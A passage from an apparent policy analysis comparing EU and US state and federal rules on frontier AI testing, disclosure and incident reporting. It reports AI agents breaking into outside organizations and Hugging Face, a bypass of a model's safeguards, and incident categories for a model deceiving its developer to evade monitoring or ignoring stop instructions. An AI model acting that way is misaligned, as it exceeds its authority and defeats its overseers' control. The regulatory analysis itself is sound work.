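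Company A would therefore choose its own tiers, run many of its own tests and make the final decision. The main check is that officials see its reasoning in a Model Report, which it must write for the AI Office before release. The report must justify the decision and include all the relevant test results. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can read what the model wrote instead of relying on a score.

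The AI Act doesn't require third-party evaluation, as CSIS notes, but the Code of Practice does. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can skip this evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if the signatory can't appoint a qualified evaluator.

The first exception will rarely help Company A with its best model, because a model that advances the frontier has no equally capable predecessor. But it could let the company avoid hiring evaluators again for each smaller variant. The scope of the second exception depends on how hard the AI Office expects a company to look for evaluators. Few organizations can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, so some companies will claim this exception in good faith.

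After release, Company A would also have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. It couldn't train on their tests or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It normally couldn't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. No enacted American law gives outside researchers comparable access.

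### Testing by the AI Office

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has also been able to test a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so to check compliance when a provider's answers to a formal information request are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member governments. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine.

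*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, along with every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on initial evidence of a violation, before opening formal proceedings.

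There is no public sign that the Office has used its testing power yet. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report, describes requests to both companies. The Office sent them after the companies' AI systems broke into outside organizations and it found the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient. If the formal answers are also insufficient, the Office will have its first ground for testing. But legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, so the first test might begin with an argument over jurisdiction.

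### The states: a method of the developer's choosing

California's SB 53 requires Company A to publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, but the law doesn't prescribe any test. If Company A commits in its framework to a test by outside biologists before every release, skipping that test breaks the law. An automated quiz is probably enough if that is all the company committed to.

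The company must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. CSIS reports that New York lawmakers dropped a requirement to use outside evaluators from their original bill after fierce opposition, and that California lawmakers added a similar requirement to theirs in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. A pending Massachusetts bill also requires disclosure without making outside evaluation mandatory. A Michigan bill would make it mandatory, but that bill isn't close to passing.

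*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, since a test written in 2025 would probably be too easy for a model released in 2027. It is a weaker argument against requiring independent evaluators, because a law can require them without choosing their tests, roughly as the European Code does.

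Illinois does require an independent audit, which Company A will need every year from 2028. Because the audits are not tied to releases, a model released just after one audit could be on sale for most of a year before the next.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would go further than any state. Within 180 days of passage, the Under Secretary of Commerce would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and a framework that promised only a question-and-answer test would probably not meet them.

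Company A would also have to hire a third party each year to audit whether it had complied with its framework. The auditor's report would describe any material deviations from the framework and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. The auditor would see unredacted records and have access to staff and systems. The company could require the auditor to work on its premises and take no copies.

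Company A's revenue and AI spending put it in the top federal tier, so it would also need a verifier, a private organization licensed by the Under Secretary to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard is that the model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company couldn't soften the findings first. The company would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether it was adequate.

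A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

The supply of verifiers may be the bill's weak point. Company A's duty would begin a year after the government first licensed a verifier with room for more work, so if nobody qualified, it would never begin. The bill tries to attract firms by protecting them from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This would save a small testing firm from ruin over a disaster it couldn't have foreseen, but it would also remove much of the financial pressure to be careful.

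The remaining check on a verification firm is its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the firm had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the firm had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and seen the developer ignore it. Losing the license would end the firm's business as a verifier, which is a strong deterrent if the Under Secretary is willing to revoke licenses. Revoking one may be hard if only two or three firms are licensed.

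Company A would have to meet the duties of the lower tiers as well as its own, so in a normal year it would have one compliance audit and at least two verifier's reports. If the approach in Trahan's November summary prevailed and the Illinois law survived, the company might need a second audit for Illinois, which would duplicate the first. A single audit could perhaps serve both laws with some extra legal checking, and the auditors whom six companies promised to hire under the White House accord might do the same work.

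### Voluntary review in Washington

No federal law now requires Company A to test anything, but several agencies want early access to the model. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. Executive Order 14409 encourages developers to give access 30 days before release, which for Company A would be August 2.

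Developers may be under more pressure to agree than "voluntary" suggests. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI received a request in June to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes an unnamed developer that agreed to a similar government request after previewing its models to officials. The two accounts probably concern the same release. The developer called the arrangement a short-term step toward wider availability. A company with a finished model would find it hard to refuse an agency it has to deal with again.

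### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The EU and American laws also differ on which risks the tests should look for. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The American definitions are narrower and set numerical thresholds.

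| | EU systemic risk | SB 53 catastrophic risk | FRONTIER Act catastrophic risk, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | No figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as SB 53 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered if the model gives expert-level help | Covered if the help isn't publicly available |
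| Cyberattacks | Covered | Covered if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Also covered if the model helps a person make a cyber weapon |
| Loss of control | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large-scale manipulation | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Violations of fundamental rights | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The difference on cyberattacks matters for the newest models. SB 53's list seems to exclude a hacker who uses a model to write an attack but launches it personally, because the model didn't act alone. The FRONTIER Act would cover that case if the attack were damaging enough, and EU rules would cover it with no minimum damage.

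The phrase "one incident" could also exclude harm made up of many small losses. Suppose criminals use a model to run a million separate frauds and take $2,000 from each victim. The total loss is $2 billion, but a lawyer could argue that no single incident came close to $1 billion. European law has no such limit, and its phrase "at scale" comes close to describing this kind of harm.

A model that is unusually good at changing voters' minds would need testing for manipulation in Europe but not in the United States. The American laws avoid a difficulty by leaving manipulation out. It is fairly clear what a dangerous result looks like in a test of weapons knowledge, but much less clear how persuasive a model has to be before it threatens society. The American thresholds based on deaths are also hard to apply. No evaluation measures deaths, so a developer has to estimate what people would do with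 the abilities that the tests reveal.

The duties differ but do not conflict, so Company A can run one testing program based on the European list and reuse the results on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in the United States. A program based only on SB 53 would not cover enough to meet the European requirements.

The standards for acceptable risk also differ. The federal verifier would weigh catastrophic risk against expected benefits, while the Code's section on acceptance criteria requires a safety margin and doesn't mention benefits. A very useful model might therefore satisfy the verifier but fail the risk tiers Company A had set for Europe. Company A could comply with both by holding the model to the stricter standard, at least in Europe.

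### Clashes over auditors, timing and internal use

The independence rules make it difficult for Company A to hire one outside firm for every job. Under the FRONTIER Act, neither the yearly auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, though the company can pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. A verifier would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole, under rules that the Under Secretary hasn't written. A firm that earned most of its income from evaluating AI models for their developers might not qualify.

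When the Commission judges the independence of an expert it might appoint to test a model, it must consider the expert's contracts with the company under investigation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A firm that audited Company A for Illinois in the spring would therefore be a doubtful choice as the Commission's expert that autumn, as would a firm that had worked only for Company A's competitors.

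This mismatch is more of a problem for regulators than for Company A, which doesn't choose the Commission's experts. Qualified testers are scarce, and each regime's rules may disqualify people with experience under another. The Commission must "take into account" past contracts but need not reject everyone who has them.

The deadlines differ more plainly. The full European assessment and the Model Report are due before release, and the framework is due months earlier, by February 8. SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act allow the developer to publish its transparency report on release day. The audits and verifier's reports follow their own schedules, and the federal review is optional. Company A can meet every deadline by following the European schedule, or it can release the model in the United States first and in Europe when the assessment is ready. If federal testers find a problem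 in August and the company adds a safeguard, it may have to repeat some of its European tests.

EU reporting duties could appear to conflict with federal secrecy requirements. The Model Report must include all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, but federal reviewers may test a model with classified benchmarks and forbid the company to share the scores. The Code requires outside evaluators' reports only as far as confidentiality obligations allow. It also lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its methods, so Company A could run its own unclassified test of the same ability and report that result.

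The second involves logging. If Company A's published framework promises to record all access to its models, California law requires the company to keep that promise. But the Commission could order it to switch off logging during a test. The company could meet both duties by writing an exception for regulators into its framework, provided somebody notices the problem in time.

The rules are least settled for models that a company never sells. The FRONTIER Act's July text expressly covers them. It would require a large developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, and the verifier's work would also cover internal use.

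It is not entirely clear whether Company C, which has $40 million in revenue and a top-tier model, would have European duties if it used the model only for its own research. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it probably would not. But *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission's earlier answers to common questions, limits the exception for internal use. A model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes applies only if, among other things, the model doesn't have systemic risk. On this reading, Company C's model would not qualify for the exception.

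Company C could still argue that a research tool running only in California isn't in service in the EU. If that argument succeeds, only the American duties apply. If it fails, the company would need the full European assessment for a model that is subject to much lighter duties in California.

### The June 2026 export directive

The best candidate for a real contradiction came from export law, which regulates sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown, the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

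Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had tested the safeguards with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute in the weeks before Fable's launch, but this cooperation didn't protect it from the order.

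The directive lasted 18 days. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 it withdrew the requirement entirely, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the same date. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments.

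The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions the department issued between 2009 and 2014, which businesses had taken to mean that using software remotely isn't an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The withdrawal ended the order but didn't settle whether the department could issue another.

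European officials had wanted access to Mythos since the spring because it can find security flaws. Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026), a Russian-language news story from May, reports that the Commission signaled it could demand access to such models once its new powers began in August. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic told the Commission it needed US government permission.

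The June order then cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among others. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that companies such as Dragos and Cisco kept an earlier preview version. A Commission spokesman responded that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners (quoted in Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*). ENISA received Mythos 5 in September but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

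None of this put Anthropic under two incompatible legal duties, because the directive ended on June 30 and the Commission's power to demand access began on August 2. ENISA's access was also negotiated, and no public report describes it as a demand under Article 92.

The result could be different if Washington issued a similar order now. Suppose the Commission asked to test Company A's model a month after it went on sale in Europe, and the Commerce Department then required a license for any foreign access. Giving the Commission access without a license would break American law, and refusing would risk a European fine. Moving the test to California wouldn't help, because the June order also covered foreigners in the United States. The Commission could perhaps appoint an American expert, but the expert would work for a foreign government body, and it is uncertain whether the department would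 accept that.

A total American ban on foreign access would also stop European sales, so the Commission could investigate only the period before the ban. A narrower rule could cause a more lasting problem if it let Europeans use a model online, with its safeguards on, but barred sending its weights abroad. Company A could then keep selling in Europe but could not hand over the weights, which the July regulation expressly lets the Commission demand.

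Mayer Brown notes that a January 2025 rule extended export controls to model weights, although the Trump administration has chosen not to enforce it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could have a similar effect by restricting a model's release to particular categories of people. Unlike the June letter, a final emergency order would need written findings and criteria for lifting it, but the bill's procedure for issuing one doesn't mention foreign regulators.

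If an American rule of this kind blocked a European demand for a model's weights, the developer could not comply with both. The US government could resolve the conflict by granting a license. The Commission could resolve it by testing the model through an online connection, since its regulation requires it to request only the access appropriate to the purpose of the test.

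## Disclosure duties

Company A can run one testing program for every regime, but it must write up the results several times. Its release on September 1, 2027 requires a dozen documents under European and state law, counting only once any document that serves both California and New York. The table assumes the company has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The last four rows show what the FRONTIER Act would add if Congress passed it in 2027 with the July wording.

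| Law | Document | Reader | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notice of training compute | European Commission | January 11 |
| EU | Full safety framework | AI Office | February 15 |
| EU | Model Report | AI Office | By September 1 |
| EU | Technical documentation | AI Office, if it asks | Ready by September 1 |
| EU | Information for downstream companies | Companies that build on the model | Ready by September 1 |
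| EU | Summary of training content | Public | By September 1 |
| EU | Summaries of the framework and Model Report | Public | No fixed date |
| California, New York | Frontier AI framework | Public | Already due; yearly review |
| California, New York | Transparency report | Public | By September 1 |
| California, New York | Summary of risk from internal use | State officials only | Every three months |
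| California | Training-data documentation (AB 2013) | Public | By September 1 |
| New York | Ownership statement | Department of Financial Services | Before developing, deploying or operating the model there |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier AI framework | Public | 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency report | Public | By September 1 |
| FRONTIER Act | Redacted audit report | Public, federal officials, state attorneys general who opt in | Yearly |
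| FRONTIER Act | Registration | Commerce Department, which keeps a public registry | No date in the sponsor's summary |

### What the documents contain

California requires the frontier AI framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risk from using its own models internally. Company A must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York's list is the same, except that a developer must describe how it "handles" each subject rather than how it "approaches" it. Gluck thinks the different wording may make no practical difference.

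Company A publishes its transparency report with the model. Besides the basic facts that every frontier developer gives, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and any other steps it took under its framework. It can include this information in its system card, the technical document that most leading laboratories already publish with a new model, so the report may add a few pages of writing.

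The third state document is confidential. Suppose Company A's engineers start using the model in June, three months before customers do. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. SB 53 provides a confidential channel for these summaries and exempts them from the state's public records law, although Gluck's comparison describes them as public.

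In Europe, the technical documentation covers the model's design, training methods, data, energy use and evaluation results. Company A doesn't file it, but has to keep it current and provide it on request. Company A also gives a shorter set of information to companies that build the model into their own products, so they can understand its abilities and limits. According to Mondaq, these companies can complain to the AI Office if a provider breaks the rules, which gives them a reason to check the documentation.

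The European safety framework covers most of the same subjects as the Californian one but requires more detail on who is in charge. SB 53 refers to "internal governance practices", while the Code requires a company to assign four separate responsibilities, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the other three are adequate.

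New York's extra document is an ownership statement, not a safety disclosure. As Gluck described it in January 2026, it gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it or its parent in the past five years. A listed company only has to name holders of 50% or more, so Company A, which has no controlling investor, would name nobody if it were listed.

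The company must renew the statement every two years and after any ownership transfer or material change to the information. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for Company A. A stronger sanction is the ban on large developers developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The department publishes a list of the developers that have filed and charges them for the program's running costs.

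The FRONTIER Act would require a transparency report similar to California's, but every frontier developer, even one as small as Company C, would have to include its risk assessments. Large developers under the Act would also report catastrophic risk from their models, including from internal use, to the Under Secretary of Commerce.

### Public in America, on file in Brussels

The rules differ mainly in who gets to read the safety documents. The American laws require the company to publish its framework and risk summaries on its website. In Europe, the company sends its full framework and Model Report to the AI Office, and signatories to the Code are expected to publish summaries only as far as doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

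OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, has different legal roles in California and the EU. It is the company's entire frontier AI framework in California, but in the EU it is only the public summary of a longer Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI doesn't publish. For example, the public text includes little more on the division of responsibility than a statement that the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary exercises systemic risk oversight "for EU purposes". SB 53 gives California officials no legal right to receive the longer version.

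Publication makes sense for the states. SB 53 gives California no power to test a model, so journalists, researchers and rival companies do much of the checking, and they can only check what they can see. But a company has good reason to make few promises if it knows they will be public and enforceable. OpenAI's text on outside experts begins "We may solicit and obtain input", which does not commit it to consulting them.

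Filing lets a company describe a weakness in its safeguards to the AI Office without revealing it to attackers, and the Office receives sample outputs that no company would publish. But the public can't tell whether officials read the file carefully. If the Office overlooked serious flaws in a test, outsiders might never know that the test took place.

Neither the American nor the European rules are entirely consistent about what they make public. The American summaries of internal use are secret, though they cover the period when the public knows least about a model. Europe's summary of training content is public.

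### Redaction

SB 53 allows a company to redact a document on certain grounds, such as trade secrets or public safety. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The statute doesn't require anyone to approve a redaction, but the five-year rule is presumably there so that the attorney general can check one later.

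Suppose Company A's testers find a way of phrasing requests that defeats the model's biological safeguards. In its Californian report, the company can remove the method on public safety grounds and note that it has removed the description of a safeguard weakness. The AI Office gets the full method. The European public summary can leave it out without a note, because the Code allows removals that protect safeguards or sensitive commercial information and doesn't require the company to mention them. Readers of the European summary may therefore learn less about what is missing than readers of the Californian report.

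The Code lets a company redact its Model Report where national security law requires it. This exception removes some of the potential conflict with American secrecy rules, but it does not cover ordinary trade secrets.

The FRONTIER Act would add its own ground for redaction, the protection of "risk-prevention mechanisms", according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A frontier AI framework consists largely of descriptions of such mechanisms, so a broad reading would let a company redact most of the document it is supposed to publish. The term therefore needs a narrow definition.

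Different versions of a disclosure can also undermine each other. If Company A redacts its filtering method in California as a trade secret but describes the method in its European summary, it can hardly claim the redaction was necessary. So someone has to compare the versions line by line before release.

### False statements, and readers who compare

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Neither ban covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

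The first ban also covers statements outside the documents that the law requires, such as blog posts and interviews. But the penalty clause, which has a maximum of $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. If Company C lied about its model, it would break the law without facing that penalty. California could probably use its general Unfair Competition Law instead, which covers unlawful business practices.

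The EU can fine a company for an inaccurate, incomplete or misleading reply to a formal request from officials. Mondaq puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and 3% is $600 million for Company A. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty for violating its transparency rules is $1 million per violation per day, so a false statement left uncorrected for a month could cost about $30 million.

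Even accurate disclosures can appear to conflict. Suppose Company A's tests show that the model helps a skilled hacker write attacks much faster but can't carry out an attack alone. SB 53 seems to exclude attacks that a person launches, so the company could accurately state in its transparency report that it found no catastrophic risk from cyberattacks. In its Model Report, it would treat the same result as a systemic risk that needs safeguards.

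Both statements are true under their own definitions, but they look bad side by side. EU confidentiality rules limit what the Commission can pass on, but a state attorney general could subpoena the company's own copy. The company would argue that it acted in good faith, and that argument would be much easier to make if the public report had given the statutory definition in the same sentence and mentioned the help to human hackers.

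A disclosure that is harmless in California can also create risk in Europe. OpenAI's public framework sets out three risk tiers each for cyber offense, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". The company thinks monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than testing before it. In Europe, where companies must assess manipulation, this passage could read as an admission that part of the framework is unfinished. The unpublished version may contain more.

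On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI in a case that tests how far public assurances can bind a company. The suit followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control, and that it broke its own internal policies.

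IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims in the suit, unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which relies on SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant and wants OpenAI to give up profits. SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times higher, but the total under the older unfair competition law depends on how many violations a court counts. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims, but a company can't assume that a safety promise has legal weight only when a frontier statute requires it.

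The complaint also objects that OpenAI answered subpoenas with redacted copies of its communications. SB 53's redaction rule wouldn't apply to those copies because it covers only documents that a developer publishes.

Employees often expose false statements. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously within the company. Gluck found no such protection in New York's RAISE Act, so the same employees would have less protection under that law if they reported a false statement.

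### Separate documents for separate regimes

The leading companies write separate safety documents for legal compliance and for their own use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, exists alongside its older Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on compute thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. No laboratory is known to have published conflicting safety frameworks for Europe and California.

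Anthropic had earlier made the same split between legal and voluntary commitments. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary, and Anthropic will use "separate documents" where legal requirements differ from it.

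Separating the voluntary policy from the legal framework lets a company state an ambition without making it a legal duty. It also weakens one of the main arguments for SB 53. Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that laboratories can't quietly abandon their safety commitments, but the 30-day rule and the penalty for non-compliance apply only to the legal framework. A company that dropped a promise found only in its voluntary policy wouldn't have to justify the change under SB 53. It still couldn't mislead anyone about the change, because the general ban on false statements covers both documents.

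### When an updated model needs fresh documents

Developers change their models constantly after release, and the laws use different triggers for new paperwork.

California requires a transparency report with each new frontier model or "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute doesn't define that phrase. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides what qualifies, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to publish a report. New York uses the same rule. The FRONTIER Act would replace the developers' definitions with federal criteria.

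Because the European Commission treats later stages of development as the same model, an update by the same provider normally needs no new notice, but the company must keep its Model Report current. OpenAI's framework describes the trigger for updating the report as reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", for instance by further training, new uses or a serious incident.

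OpenAI also checks every six months whether the Model Report for its most capable models needs an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't changed materially, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

If Company A runs another round of reinforcement learning in November that makes the model a much better programmer, it probably needs a new report in California and an updated one in Europe. If it instead connects the model to customers' bank accounts without modifying it, California's rule may not apply, but the new use could undermine the European risk assessment. The European trigger seems better suited to AI agents, because their danger depends heavily on what people connect them to.

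Under this rule, a provider could argue that a version it released in 2026 is only a later stage of a model already on the market before August 2025, and so gets the same extra time to comply. That argument would be hard to sustain for a model with its own large pre-training run.

### Training data: the EU summary and AB 2013

California regulates training data in a separate law, AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It has no compute or revenue threshold and covers generative AI systems offered to Californians since January 2022. Company B, which has no American frontier duties, still has to comply if Californians can use its model.

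Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the twelve items that a developer must post in a "high-level summary". They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number of data points, when the data were collected and first used, and whether they include personal information or copyrighted works. The developer must also disclose whether it used synthetic data.

The EU summary is required for every general-purpose model and follows an official template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary describes public and private datasets in detail and lists all the large public ones. Under the template, it also lists the domain names that supplied the most scraped web content.

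A newspaper publisher would learn more from the European document, because its list of domains might include the publisher's website. Most text on the web is under copyright, so the publisher would learn almost nothing about its own articles from a "yes" to California's copyright question. California does ask for some other useful details, such as when the data was collected. A company could use the same research for both documents, but neither replaces the other.

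AB 2013 and the European template have nearly the same rules for updates. AB 2013 applies again when a new version materially changes a system's performance, including through fine-tuning. Under the European template, providers are expected to update their disclosure when further training on new data makes it necessary, with a check every six months.

Trade secrets complicate disclosure in both the EU and California, because how a company chooses and cleans its data can be among its main advantages over rivals. AB 2013 doesn't specify how much detail a high-level summary needs, so cautious lawyers will keep it short.

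Early compliance with the EU rule was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded five public summaries of training data in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Four passed, including one from Swiss AI that earned top marks throughout, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The researchers found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. If small open-source teams can write an adequate summary, cost isn't a convincing excuse for the largest companies. Some of those companies may have relied on the extra time allowed for older models, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rule.

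*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even a complete summary wouldn't bring much accountability, because the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset stay hidden. This is a fair criticism of both laws. AB 2013 comes a little closer to what Orr wants by requiring developers to say whether they cleaned or modified the data and why, but a company can answer in a sentence.

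### The AI Office's first requests

Sources disagree about when in August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) give August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he probably saw the letters.

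August 24 is almost certainly right. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on August 26, already quoted Commissioner Henna Virkkunen on the requests. August 29 was a Saturday, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions that she posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. This may explain the August 29 date.

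Reports also differ on which companies received which questions. Borak (2026) cited a spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions on safety, security and training. Euractiv and Mondaq instead report that the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a training summary or hadn't responded to informal contacts, and that the safety questions went to a separate group that included some leading developers. This fits Mätzler's report that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

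On safety, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after public release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

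The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that a company that ignores one can expect a second request and then risks a fine for not answering. Mondaq lists ignoring a request among the grounds for a fine but doesn't mention a second step. On either account, the practical advice is to answer accurately.

A company that sells in California also has to check its reply to the AI Office against what it has published in that state. Its SB 53 transparency report describes how far it involved outside evaluators, and the AI Office can read that report. If the company publicly promised outside testing but tells the AI Office that evaluators had only limited access, each document can be used to question the other.

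## Incident reporting duties

A company can prepare its safety documents over months, but it has only days or hours to write an incident report, usually while it is still finding out what went wrong. The laws differ on both the deadline for these reports and what counts as an incident.

| Measure | What the developer must report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, in most cases only if they cause harm | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
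| New York RAISE Act | Same definition as California's | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Illinois SB 315 | Definition closely modeled on California's | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 72 hours after learning of it |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
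| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | As above | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | As above | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | As above | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | As above | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Critical safety incidents, often without any injury | Under Secretary of Commerce and state attorneys general who opt in | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred |

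The New York entries come from Gluck, and the Illinois deadlines come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The Code's deadlines are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* and start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

All the American texts also require faster reporting in emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The FRONTIER Act row may change, because Trahan's November rewrite would reportedly expand incident reporting.

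### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

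Only the deception category can require a report before anyone is hurt. If thieves copy Company A's weights, the company doesn't have to report it to California unless someone is later hurt as a result. That could be months later, when officials can do little about the theft.

SB 53's whistleblower rules have their own definition of "critical safety incident," which also includes theft of model weights that causes property damage. That definition only helps determine which employees are protected and doesn't expand the developer's duty to report.

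The FRONTIER Act's July text, posted on Trahan's website, uses the same four categories but removes the injury condition from theft of weights and loss of control. Company A would therefore have to report the theft within 72 hours. The bill doesn't define loss of control, and its rulemaking section lets the Under Secretary set the format of reports but not define the term. A developer would have to decide for itself whether an agent that ignored one instruction to stop had escaped its control.

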